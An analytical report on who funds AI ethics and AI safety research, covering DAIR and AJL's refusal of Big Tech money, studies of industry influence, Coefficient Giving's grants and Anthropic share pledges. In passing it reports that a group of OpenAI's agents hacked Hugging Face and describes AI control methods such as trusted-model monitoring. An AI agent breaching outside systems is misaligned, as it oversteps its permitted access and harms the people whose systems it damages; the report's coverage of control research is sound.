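1. People who study AI's harms need institutions that let them publish findings their employers or funders dislike.
2. A funder can punish criticism by withdrawing its money, and the critic's colleagues lose their jobs too.
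3. The technology leaders whom such research criticizes also control much of philanthropy, as well as the government's agenda for AI research.
4. Leaving a company for a nonprofit therefore does not make a critic independent. Independent research needs other sources of money, including dedicated government funding.

The first premise draws on her dispute with Google over the language-model paper. In a 2022 talk, reported that year in Stanford HAI's *Ethical AI Requires Institutional and Structural Change*, she argued that if institutions don't allow work on AI ethics, it won't happen. Her career also includes a counterexample. According to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems*, she was a researcher at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini wrote *Gender Shades*, which showed that facial-recognition systems from IBM and Microsoft did much worse on people with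 darker skin, particularly Black women. A company can tolerate criticism from its own staff, but the Google episode shows that this tolerance may end without warning and leave the researcher with little protection.

The second premise is plausible, although no funder is known to have cut off DAIR or AJL over its findings. Gebru exempted her first funders when she raised the possibility: "Let's say I antagonize a funder — not these, but others," she said in *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (The Washington Post, 2021). *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a clearer case of punishment, in which Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

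A company can also stop funding a group for reasons unrelated to the group's conduct. Early in 2025, Google removed 214 groups from its public list of the organizations it funds most substantially, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025). The largest category, with 58 groups, was diversity, equity and inclusion. Google said that the recipients change from year to year, and it may still fund some of the groups it removed. DAIR and AJL both work on racial bias, so relying on Google's money would have looked risky for them that spring.

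The third premise is too strong as Gebru phrased it. It does not fit the main funders of DAIR and AJL, since Ford's endowment came from cars and MacArthur's from insurance. It fits existential-risk funding better than her own, since Good Ventures' money came from Facebook shares. The premise also creates a problem for her remedy, because if technology leaders set the government's research agenda, public money would need protection from them as well. Her call for checks and balances may answer this, but she doesn't explain in the quoted passages how they would work.

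In Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, an interviewer asked Gebru how DAIR copes when technology executives support or lead most philanthropic organizations. Gebru did not dispute the description. She replied that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted, but that nobody knew how long this would last. She wanted DAIR to have enough different sources of income that losing any one would be "not a big deal", which is a different policy from refusing technology companies' money.

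### The plan to earn consulting income

DAIR intended its own revenue to provide part of that diversity. At the launch, Gebru told The Washington Post that she hoped to sustain the institute by advising organizations that needed help with ethical AI, and Tech Brew reported that DAIR would increasingly seek operating income from consulting.

Little seems to have come of the consulting idea. In the Communications of the ACM interview, held before the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, Gebru mentioned several services DAIR was considering, apparently including audits of algorithms, but no "concrete plans". DAIR's tax return for its first active year does not show whether any of its tiny program income came from consulting, and DAIR has not announced that it dropped the idea.

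Consulting might not have brought much independence. Technology companies are among the most likely buyers of advice on AI ethics, and a client can end a contract as easily as a foundation can decline to renew a grant.

### Evidence that company money affects research

The best-known study of industry ties in AI ethics is by Abdalla and Abdalla. They listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched their published CVs and websites for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Uber and OpenAI. A tie could be a grant or award as a professor, company funding as a graduate student or postdoc, or any past employment, including internships and consulting. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

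| Professors | Tie | Share of those with enough information | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | Direct funding | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% |
| AI | Direct funding | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% |
| AI ethics | Direct funding | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% |
| All computer science | Any of the three | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| AI ethics | Any of the three | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

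Missing information pushes the 97 percent figure up, because a single known tie was enough to count a professor as a "yes", while a "no" required information on all three questions. If the 16 AI ethics professors with incomplete records had no ties at all, the share would be 65 percent, still a majority. AI ethics professors were also no more likely to have received direct funding than AI professors in general, so the data don't indicate that companies single out ethicists. The four departments studied are elite and attract more company money than most, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge.

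A tie to a technology company also doesn't necessarily make a researcher biased. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had once interned at Google, which counts as a tie to Big Tech under his own definition, yet he co-wrote one of the sharpest criticisms of the industry's influence. The paper argues that researchers who need grants will drift toward questions that companies like to fund, whether or not anyone plans it. It does not claim that the companies intend to sway academics.

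*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), a later study with a larger sample, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Company-funded papers rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These shares are far below Abdalla and Abdalla's because they count only funding acknowledged in each paper, not everything a professor has received in a career. Of the company-funded papers, 12 percent were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. That may reflect better-equipped teams as much as undue influence, and the study did not examine whether the papers' findings favored their funders.

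The closest evidence of a tilt comes from a neighboring field, social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or joint research, but only 20 percent of the articles disclosed one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie. Industry ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how platforms themselves operate.

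That pattern would suit a company that preferred its users to be blamed for harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that the pattern does not prove that money caused it. Companies may have supported people who had already chosen the topic, or the topic may depend more on data and experiments that only a platform can provide.

Medicine and nutrition have stronger evidence because researchers there compared the conclusions of studies with and without industry funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition studies in which those funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those with no industry money to reach favorable rather than unfavorable conclusions. None of the AI studies above makes that comparison, which would require something like audits of the same hiring software, some paid for by the vendor and some not.

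There is direct evidence of interference inside companies. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive topics. This is weaker evidence about nonprofits that receive grants, because the scientists were Google's employees. Company ties have also gone undisclosed in policy debates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on AI regulation, including a vice president of Meta, had not disclosed their positions at companies.

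The evidence on nonprofits is even thinner. In *Tech money in civil society*, Goldenfein and Mann (2022) traced payments from technology companies to digital rights groups and found some of the relationships had lasted for years. They suspect that the money favors arguments that do not challenge the companies' business model, such as giving individuals more control over their data. But they accept that they cannot directly demonstrate a link between a group's funding and its aims.

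Refusing company money is therefore a reasonable precaution for a group that investigates those companies, most of all because the money could influence which topics the group studies. The evidence does not justify dismissing a finding about AI because a company helped pay for it. Google itself has questioned a critic's research because of its funding, objecting that the Campaign for Accountability received money from Google's rival Oracle.

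### How far a refusal reaches

Some funding is clearly "Big Tech money", but many cases are borderline. The table lists funding sources roughly from the closest company connection to the most distant.

| Source of the money | Example | Position under AI Now's rule | Known receipts by DAIR or AJL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Google | Excluded | None |
| Company's own foundation | Google.org | Probably excluded | None |
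| Legal settlement paid by a company | Class actions over privacy | Unclear | None |
| Founder's private fortune | Kapor Center, Democracy Fund | Not mentioned | Kapor to DAIR, Democracy Fund to AJL |
| Nonprofit with technology revenue | Mozilla Foundation | Not mentioned | Possibly DAIR, through Humanity AI |
| Endowment that owns technology shares | Any large, diversified foundation | Not mentioned | Probably both |

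A company normally funds its foundation and chooses the foundation's leaders, so the two differ mainly in legal form. If an organization refused money from the company but not from its foundation, the company could give the same money through the foundation. The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's.

When a company settles a class action, some of the money may go to nonprofits instead of the people who were harmed. Goldenfein and Mann count these payments among the financial ties they traced. They are an odder kind of tie because the company pays after being sued, so the money looks more like a penalty than a gift. But if the company has a say in who receives the money, it can still favor groups that cause it little trouble.

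Founders' fortunes are the hardest to classify, because whether they count as technology company money depends on the person. Mitch Kapor made his money with Lotus, a 1980s software company, and later invested early in Uber, which is on Abdalla and Abdalla's list of Big Tech companies. Pierre Omidyar, who set up Democracy Fund, founded eBay, which is not on the list. Neither man runs one of the companies that DAIR and AJL mostly criticize. Eric Schmidt, by contrast, used to run Google. Abdalla and Abdalla relay a report in The Intercept that he took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund, and note that he once cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without disclosing the funding.

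A rule against accepting money from any technology founder would exclude Good Ventures, and with it most existential-risk funding. It would also have ruled out one of DAIR's launch funders and AJL's Democracy Fund grant. Anyone who objects to Moskovitz's money because it came from Facebook needs a further reason to accept Kapor's or Omidyar's. One possible reason is that the donor has little to lose from the research. Applying that test requires checking the donor's current shareholdings and control over grants, so the result could differ for the same donor from year to year.

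Mozilla is a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. That company has long earned most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Google does not choose Mozilla's grantees, but it could badly hurt Mozilla by not renewing the deal. Mozilla, Kapor and Omidyar Network (another of Omidyar's organizations) all belong to Humanity AI. DAIR's 2026 grant came from Humanity AI's pooled fund, so it may include money from any of the three that paid in, and DAIR could not separate that money from the rest.

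The term is not useful for endowments. A foundation that holds a broad index of US shares owns part of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and gains a little when they do well. Those companies have no say in its grants, and one critical report would hardly affect the value of a diversified portfolio. A nonprofit that refused money with even this slight a connection to technology companies could seek funding from almost no large foundations.

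### The case for accepting company money

Some groups think they can do more good by working with the companies, reasoning that guidance is more likely to change products if the people who build them helped write it. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice with universities and civil society groups.

The partnership's record on this is disputed. The human rights organization Access Now resigned in 2020 and reported that it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. Abdalla and Abdalla quote another complaint, that no nonprofit member had any power, so their names mainly lent legitimacy to the companies. Gebru's experience at Google is also evidence against working from within. She told The Washington Post that even as a team leader there, she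 changed more policies by publishing papers that outsiders took up than by raising concerns internally.

Other groups take company money without giving companies a role in their governance. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepts corporate donations under its own ethical guidelines, according to EDRi's *Funding*. Ford and MacArthur both supported EDRi in 2025, so neither foundation requires its grantees to refuse company money.

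Some scholarship also supports industry funding. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more, and it credits such funding with opening up more novel topics. However, companies may choose academics who were already productive. The AI ethics community is divided. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey of people around one of the field's main conferences, one respondent wanted to limit company researchers' role in organizing the event, while others hoped to find a way for industry to contribute.

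Access to data is a better argument for working with technology companies than money is. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about the neutrality of company research, but the study also stresses that companies have large-scale data on how people use AI that outsiders lack. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) concludes that most findings about technology's harmful effects remain trade secrets. A group that refuses company money may therefore be independent but unable to see what it most wants to study. Taking a company's grant would not guarantee access, though, and Abdalla and Abdalla prefer legislation that would force companies to open their systems to unaffiliated researchers.

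DAIR's independence has kept it small. TIME observed at the launch that the institute's funding had few ties to Silicon Valley but would pay for only "a small handful of studies". Gebru sees some advantage in this, telling Scientific American that "constraints breed innovation". She pointed to Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organization that built its own computing cluster for language revitalization instead of renting from Google or Amazon. That approach works better for language tools than for research on the largest AI models, which cost far more to run and which outsiders can often study only through the companies' own services.

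Refusing company money also leaves both groups with fewer alternatives to Ford and MacArthur. The foundations don't sell AI, so they have no commercial reason to object to criticism of it, but either one could still end much of the groups' work by not renewing a grant.

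## Open Philanthropy's AI spending, from its first grants to Coefficient Giving in 2026

DAIR and AJL rely mainly on two foundations, while existential-risk organizations as a group rely mainly on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and is expected to commit $1 billion or more in 2026.

### The donors behind the grants

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities. According to GiveWell (2017), the partnership became an independent organization in June 2017, under the name Open Philanthropy.

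Other donors now supply a noticeable part of the money, and Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research center on philanthropy, that more are joining all the time. In 2025 the organization directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Moskovitz and Tuna therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. Their share of the AI grants is probably higher, because much of the outside money has gone to other causes. In a statement for Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient counted more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing over the last few years. (Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.)

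Coefficient recommends grants, but Good Ventures decides which to fund. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation announced that it would leave several small causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives conservative groups working on AI policy as an example of grantees that may not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient can suggest such groups to the other donors it advises, but few of those donors give as much as Good Ventures.

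### How Coefficient chooses causes

Coefficient compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, three criteria that effective altruists commonly use. One standard version of the method multiplies them:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance here is the good done by solving 1 percent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 percent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. An extra $1 million adds 10 percent to a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1 percent to one that spends $1 billion. If the two fields' problems were equally important and tractable, the money would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

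The size of the possible damage explains better than neglectedness why Open Philanthropy chose to fund AI safety rather than work on AI harms. AI safety was a small field when Open Philanthropy entered it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated global spending on it at about $9 million in 2017. But donors were not spending heavily on AI harms at that time either. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes the chief executive, Alexander Berger, on the original reasoning: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome."

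The ranking therefore depends on an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, which nobody can check. If that chance is even 1 percent, reducing it slightly can outweigh almost any harm AI does now. Someone who puts the chance near zero, or who thinks such a number has no sound basis, can apply the same three criteria and rank discrimination and surveillance first.

Once Coefficient has chosen its causes, it tries to divide money among them so that the last dollar does about as much good in each. In his letter, Berger calls this approach "marginalist" and describes a partial shift away from it. As budgets grow, he wants staff to spend more time helping to start organizations, which takes a lot of work before there is anything to fund.

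### AI grants up to 2024

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Few people worked on the subject, so it paid mainly for young research centers and training. Its largest early grants included $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in 2017, and $55 million over five years to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025).

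*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an outside count based on the public grant database, estimates that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety by the end of 2024, or 12 percent of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. The count covers work on risks from advanced AI and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. The average grant was $1.67 million but the median was $257,000, so a small number of large grants account for much of the money. Multi-year grants also make annual totals hard to compare. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley $11 million to use over five years.

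The 12 percent figure may be a little high, because the $2.8 billion total looks too low. *Coefficient Giving*, a copy of the organization's Wikipedia article, gives a total of more than $4 billion by June 2025. Even if all of the roughly $1 billion for 2025 had been given by June, the total through 2024 would be about $3 billion, and $336 million is 11 percent of that.

The yearly figures come from several counts with different boundaries.

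| Year | Amount | Who counted and what |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $40 million | 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit: AI safety giving by all effective altruists, from Open Philanthropy's database |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Outside count: Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient: the same work |
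| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient: the same work |

The last three figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). "Fieldbuilding" means training people and helping new organizations start.

The jump between 2023 and 2024 is probably smaller than it looks. Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 alone equals half of the $336 million that the outside count found for all years up to then. The outside total is more likely to be too low than too high, because the count may use a narrower definition and was last updated in January 2025, before the database could have listed all of the previous autumn's grants.

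### Growth in 2025 and 2026

An August 2026 roundup of AI safety funders gives a higher figure for 2025, about $400 million. This is a best guess based on the public grants of two Coefficient funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. The second fund also covers other dangers, so the total may include grants that have little to do with AI. The total also excludes any grants that Coefficient has not published.

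The number of grants suggests the public lists are incomplete. The roundup includes 226, but by Berger's account the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million. If the lists included all of those, the other grants, at most about 25, would average nearly $10 million each. More likely, the lists omit some small grants or combine several into one entry. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is safer for the year, although its description of that figure does not explicitly mention policy work.

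The roundup projects $1 billion for 2026, in line with Coefficient's statement in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. Six months earlier, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might concentrate on organizations that could grow later. But in August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

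Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving quickly. Its staff now think that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a large increase in donations, much of it from shareholders in AI companies, and want organizations to be large enough to use the money well when it comes.

AI's share of the whole budget has also grown, from about a quarter in 2024 to about a third in 2025, and is probably a little under half in 2026. Smith reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but the total is likely to be higher, since *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) describes a single gift in July about as large as the entire AI forecast.

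These are approved amounts, and some of the money will reach grantees much later. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years (about $23 million a year) for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years (about $35 million a year) for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Grantees will therefore spend well under $1 billion in 2026.

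Coefficient has also made approval quicker. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation. Faster approval helps grantees plan and hire. But Coefficient no longer writes the public summaries it used to, so outsiders get less explanation of much larger funding decisions.

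### What the money buys

Technical research has grown fastest. Grants from Coefficient's technical safety team rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, or from 27 to 45 percent of its AI commitments if those totals include all of the team's grants. (The $46 million in the table above is a different figure, for a different year.)

The largest technical grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Resolution had existed only since June. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. A list of approved amounts would show the full $160 million, although Resolution may never receive the additional $52 million.

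Resolution plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory, and to have AI systems do part of the theoretical work. It argues that companies are building dangerous systems faster than academics and small nonprofits can study them, so safety research needs comparable speed, computing power and pay. Coefficient is its only funder for now. They went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, which is very fast for a new organization. The grant is more than 20 times the total of DAIR's published grants since 2021, but Resolution has not published how long it lasts, so outsiders cannot calculate the yearly amount.

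Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025, before the newer two-year grant. Redwood helped develop "AI control", the practice of setting up safeguards that still work if an AI system tries to get around them. One method has a weaker but more trusted model check the stronger model's output. In July 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, including Redwood, to analyze the breach. Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, since governments have struggled to keep the staff for such work.

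Some technical groups have major funders besides Coefficient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $460,000 for general support.

Policy grants pay for research that governments might use. The Center for a New American Security and RAND, two US think tanks, have used them to study controls built into AI chips and ways to prevent the theft of AI models. Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and model performance that newspapers and the British government have cited. Coefficient's $68 million renewal grant to Epoch is more than double what it gave the group over the previous four years. Coefficient acknowledges that the source of money matters more in policy work than in causes such as direct services,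 because a policy group's funders affect its influence. A group with other donors may therefore be more persuasive than one that depends on Good Ventures, even with the same budget.

Training grants are usually much smaller. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs beginners with experienced researchers, grew out of a student project that received $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it ran several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and it reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure probably overstates the program's effect, since some of them would have entered the field anyway. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records about $1.04 million in January 2025 for a program that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment.

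### Grants for work on present harms

No grant from Coefficient Giving or Open Philanthropy to DAIR, AJL or the AI Now Institute is known. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the nearest thing to present-harms funding, a call for proposals from June 2026. Coefficient expected to give $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially for people in low- and middle-income countries. The call covers risks as well as benefits, so a study of AI systems that treat poor patients badly might qualify. But its title refers to "an Era of Transformative AI", which suggests more interest in large future changes than in discrimination today. The full $30 million would equal 3 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

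Some existential-risk grants help with problems that already exist. Redwood's investigation at OpenAI concerned actual damage to a company. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to a $20 million US National Science Foundation program on AI systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Such failures matter for hospitals and driverless cars as well as for a future superintelligence. None of this funds the core work of AI harms organizations, such as testing for racial bias or supporting exploited workers.

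Berger's answer to a question about American democracy suggests why. He told Smith that Coefficient spends some money on it, but not more because the cause is "not as neglected" as others. He did not address whether AI harms are neglected. Civil rights groups, universities and regulators already work on discrimination, but few of them have the money or expertise to study it in AI systems.

### Other existential-risk funders

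The August roundup also estimates what the other main funders gave to AI safety.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
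| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | Donors on an open funding website | $6 million | $6 million |

The estimates are rough, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 figure for Longview is double what it gave in the first half of the year. Coefficient made about 70 percent of the known grants by value in 2025, when a few smaller funds are included in the total. Its share may fall closer to 55 percent in 2026, even as its own giving almost triples, because Longview is growing faster and the OpenAI Foundation has started to give.

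Coefficient Giving regards its large share of funding as a weakness. It wrote in October 2025 that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and a smaller fund had supported such work first. Many of its leading grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their money, but Resolution got most of its money from Good Ventures, at least at the start.

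### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was one of the first investors in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and was once a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of a New York Times report from November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the Times, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

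Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but the Times did not confirm it. In September, Bass (2026), a critic, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He put Good Ventures Foundation's holding at more than $7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and said it was most of the foundation's portfolio. No reliable source has confirmed those figures. The size is believable, since $7 billion would be 0.7 percent of a company worth $1 trillion. Private foundations must report their investments to the IRS, so Good Ventures' return for 2025 should show whether it holds the shares.

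Critics see a conflict of interest. If Good Ventures owns the stake, it has more to give when Anthropic does well, and many of the groups that judge Anthropic's safety depend on Good Ventures for grants. Bass applies the argument to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and even says it is on Anthropic's payroll. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. This answers the payroll charge but does not fully address the indirect conflict, because it does not rule out money from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company.

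Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of this motive, since Coefficient turns down many proposals and may doubt that her campaign will work. But the suspicion is harder to dismiss because Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, and the Wikipedia article still lists him on Coefficient's board.

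Berger rejects the idea that his organization is an "Anthropic Foundation" and told Smith that it does not have the same personal stake in disputes between AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close ties to groups that benefit from its grants, and promises to deal with such conflicts openly. Berger's letter, for example, mentions that his wife works at MATS. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

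His statement is good evidence that the shares have not kept Moskovitz himself from speaking out. It is harder to tell whether they affect grantees. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes prominent safety researchers who broke with Anthropic before it went public. One of them, Steven Adler, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". But the article does not establish who pays these critics. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face breach does not show whether the shares affect grantees either, because it concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

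The transfer to a nonprofit meant the couple would not profit personally, but the charity still had a financial interest in the share price. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at a value of about $1.76 trillion and had fallen toward $1 trillion by November 28, so a stake held throughout would have lost around two-fifths of its value in nine days. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the market value of the companies being scrutinized. A crash in AI shares could shrink the budgets of groups that study AI risk, even if the risk had not changed.

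Ford has also owned a small stake in Anthropic. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that in 2024 Ford committed $5 million, and Omidyar Network $1.5 million, to buy shares from the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ford's purchase equaled about 0.03 percent of its $16 billion in assets. Even if the shares had since grown thirtyfold in value, they would make up less than 1 percent of those assets, so Ford's grants depend far less on Anthropic's success than Good Ventures' would if Bass is right.

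## Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is small compared with the Anthropic shares that the company, its founders and its staff have promised to charity. At the price of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the promised shares were worth about $250 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns OpenAI shares worth perhaps another $130 billion. Little of this money has reached nonprofits yet, and no gift from it to DAIR, AJL or the AI Now Institute is publicly known.

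### How shares become grants

A private company's shares are hard to sell, so a charity that receives some may have to wait years before it can spend the proceeds. A stock market listing gives the shares a public price and many buyers, but founders and staff usually agree to a lockup, a period after the listing in which they may not sell.

US tax law favors donors who give shares directly instead of selling them and donating the proceeds. Suppose an engineer owns $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. If she sells them first, federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 percent leaves $762,000 for charity. If she gives the shares directly, the charity can sell them tax-free and keep the full $1 million, and she can usually deduct the gift from her taxable income. *Gilded Giving 2026*, a critical report on large donors (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that taxpayers subsidize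 up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives.

Many AI employees will probably give through donor-advised funds. The donor gets the tax deduction when the shares enter the account and cannot take them back, but no rule sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity. A private foundation, by contrast, must generally pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year.

### What Anthropic has promised

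Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. A month earlier, it had announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and assigned it 5 percent of its shares. The assignment requires shareholders' approval, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Gamboa (2026) reported in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that the vote would follow the listing. Approval looks likely because the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.

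The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. It is not a charity, so it has no minimum payout and files no public tax return that lists its gifts. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but has not announced when the fund will start giving. As of October, it had also not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

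Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. The baseline is reportedly the listing price of $83 a share, so the first addition could come at $124.50. The fund would then own 7 percent of the company, worth about $148 billion, more than double the value of its stake at the listing price.

About half of Anthropic's staff participate in its share-donation program. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. If both figures are right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match. Anthropic contributes shares instead of cash,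 so other shareholders bear the cost through dilution of their stakes.

The largest pledge, and also the weakest, is from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have all promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the pledge in a January 2026 essay. Anthropic's registration document for the listing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates or recipients. The founders would lose little power by keeping their promise. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a co-founder could give away 98 percent of their stake and still have a say in the founders' joint vote.

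The table shows what each promise is worth at the listing price and at a hypothetical $55 a share, which is about a third lower and would value the company at roughly $1 trillion.

| Source | How firm | When large gifts could start | Value at $83 | Value at $55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | Needs shareholders' approval; Anthropic keeps control | No date announced | $70 billion | $47 billion |
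| Employees' pledges | Irrevocable once in a donor-advised fund | Mostly spring 2027 | $20 billion | $13 billion |
| Company match | Depends on employees' pledges | Mostly spring 2027 | $46 billion | $31 billion |
| Co-founders' pledges | Not legally binding | Partly spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | $112 billion | $74 billion |
| Total | | | About $250 billion | About $165 billion |

### The $40 billion projection

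In September 2026 Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that AI wealth would soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would be 40 times what Coefficient directed in 2025, but only 6 or 7 percent of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity that year. The projection covers giving to all causes, not just AI safety.

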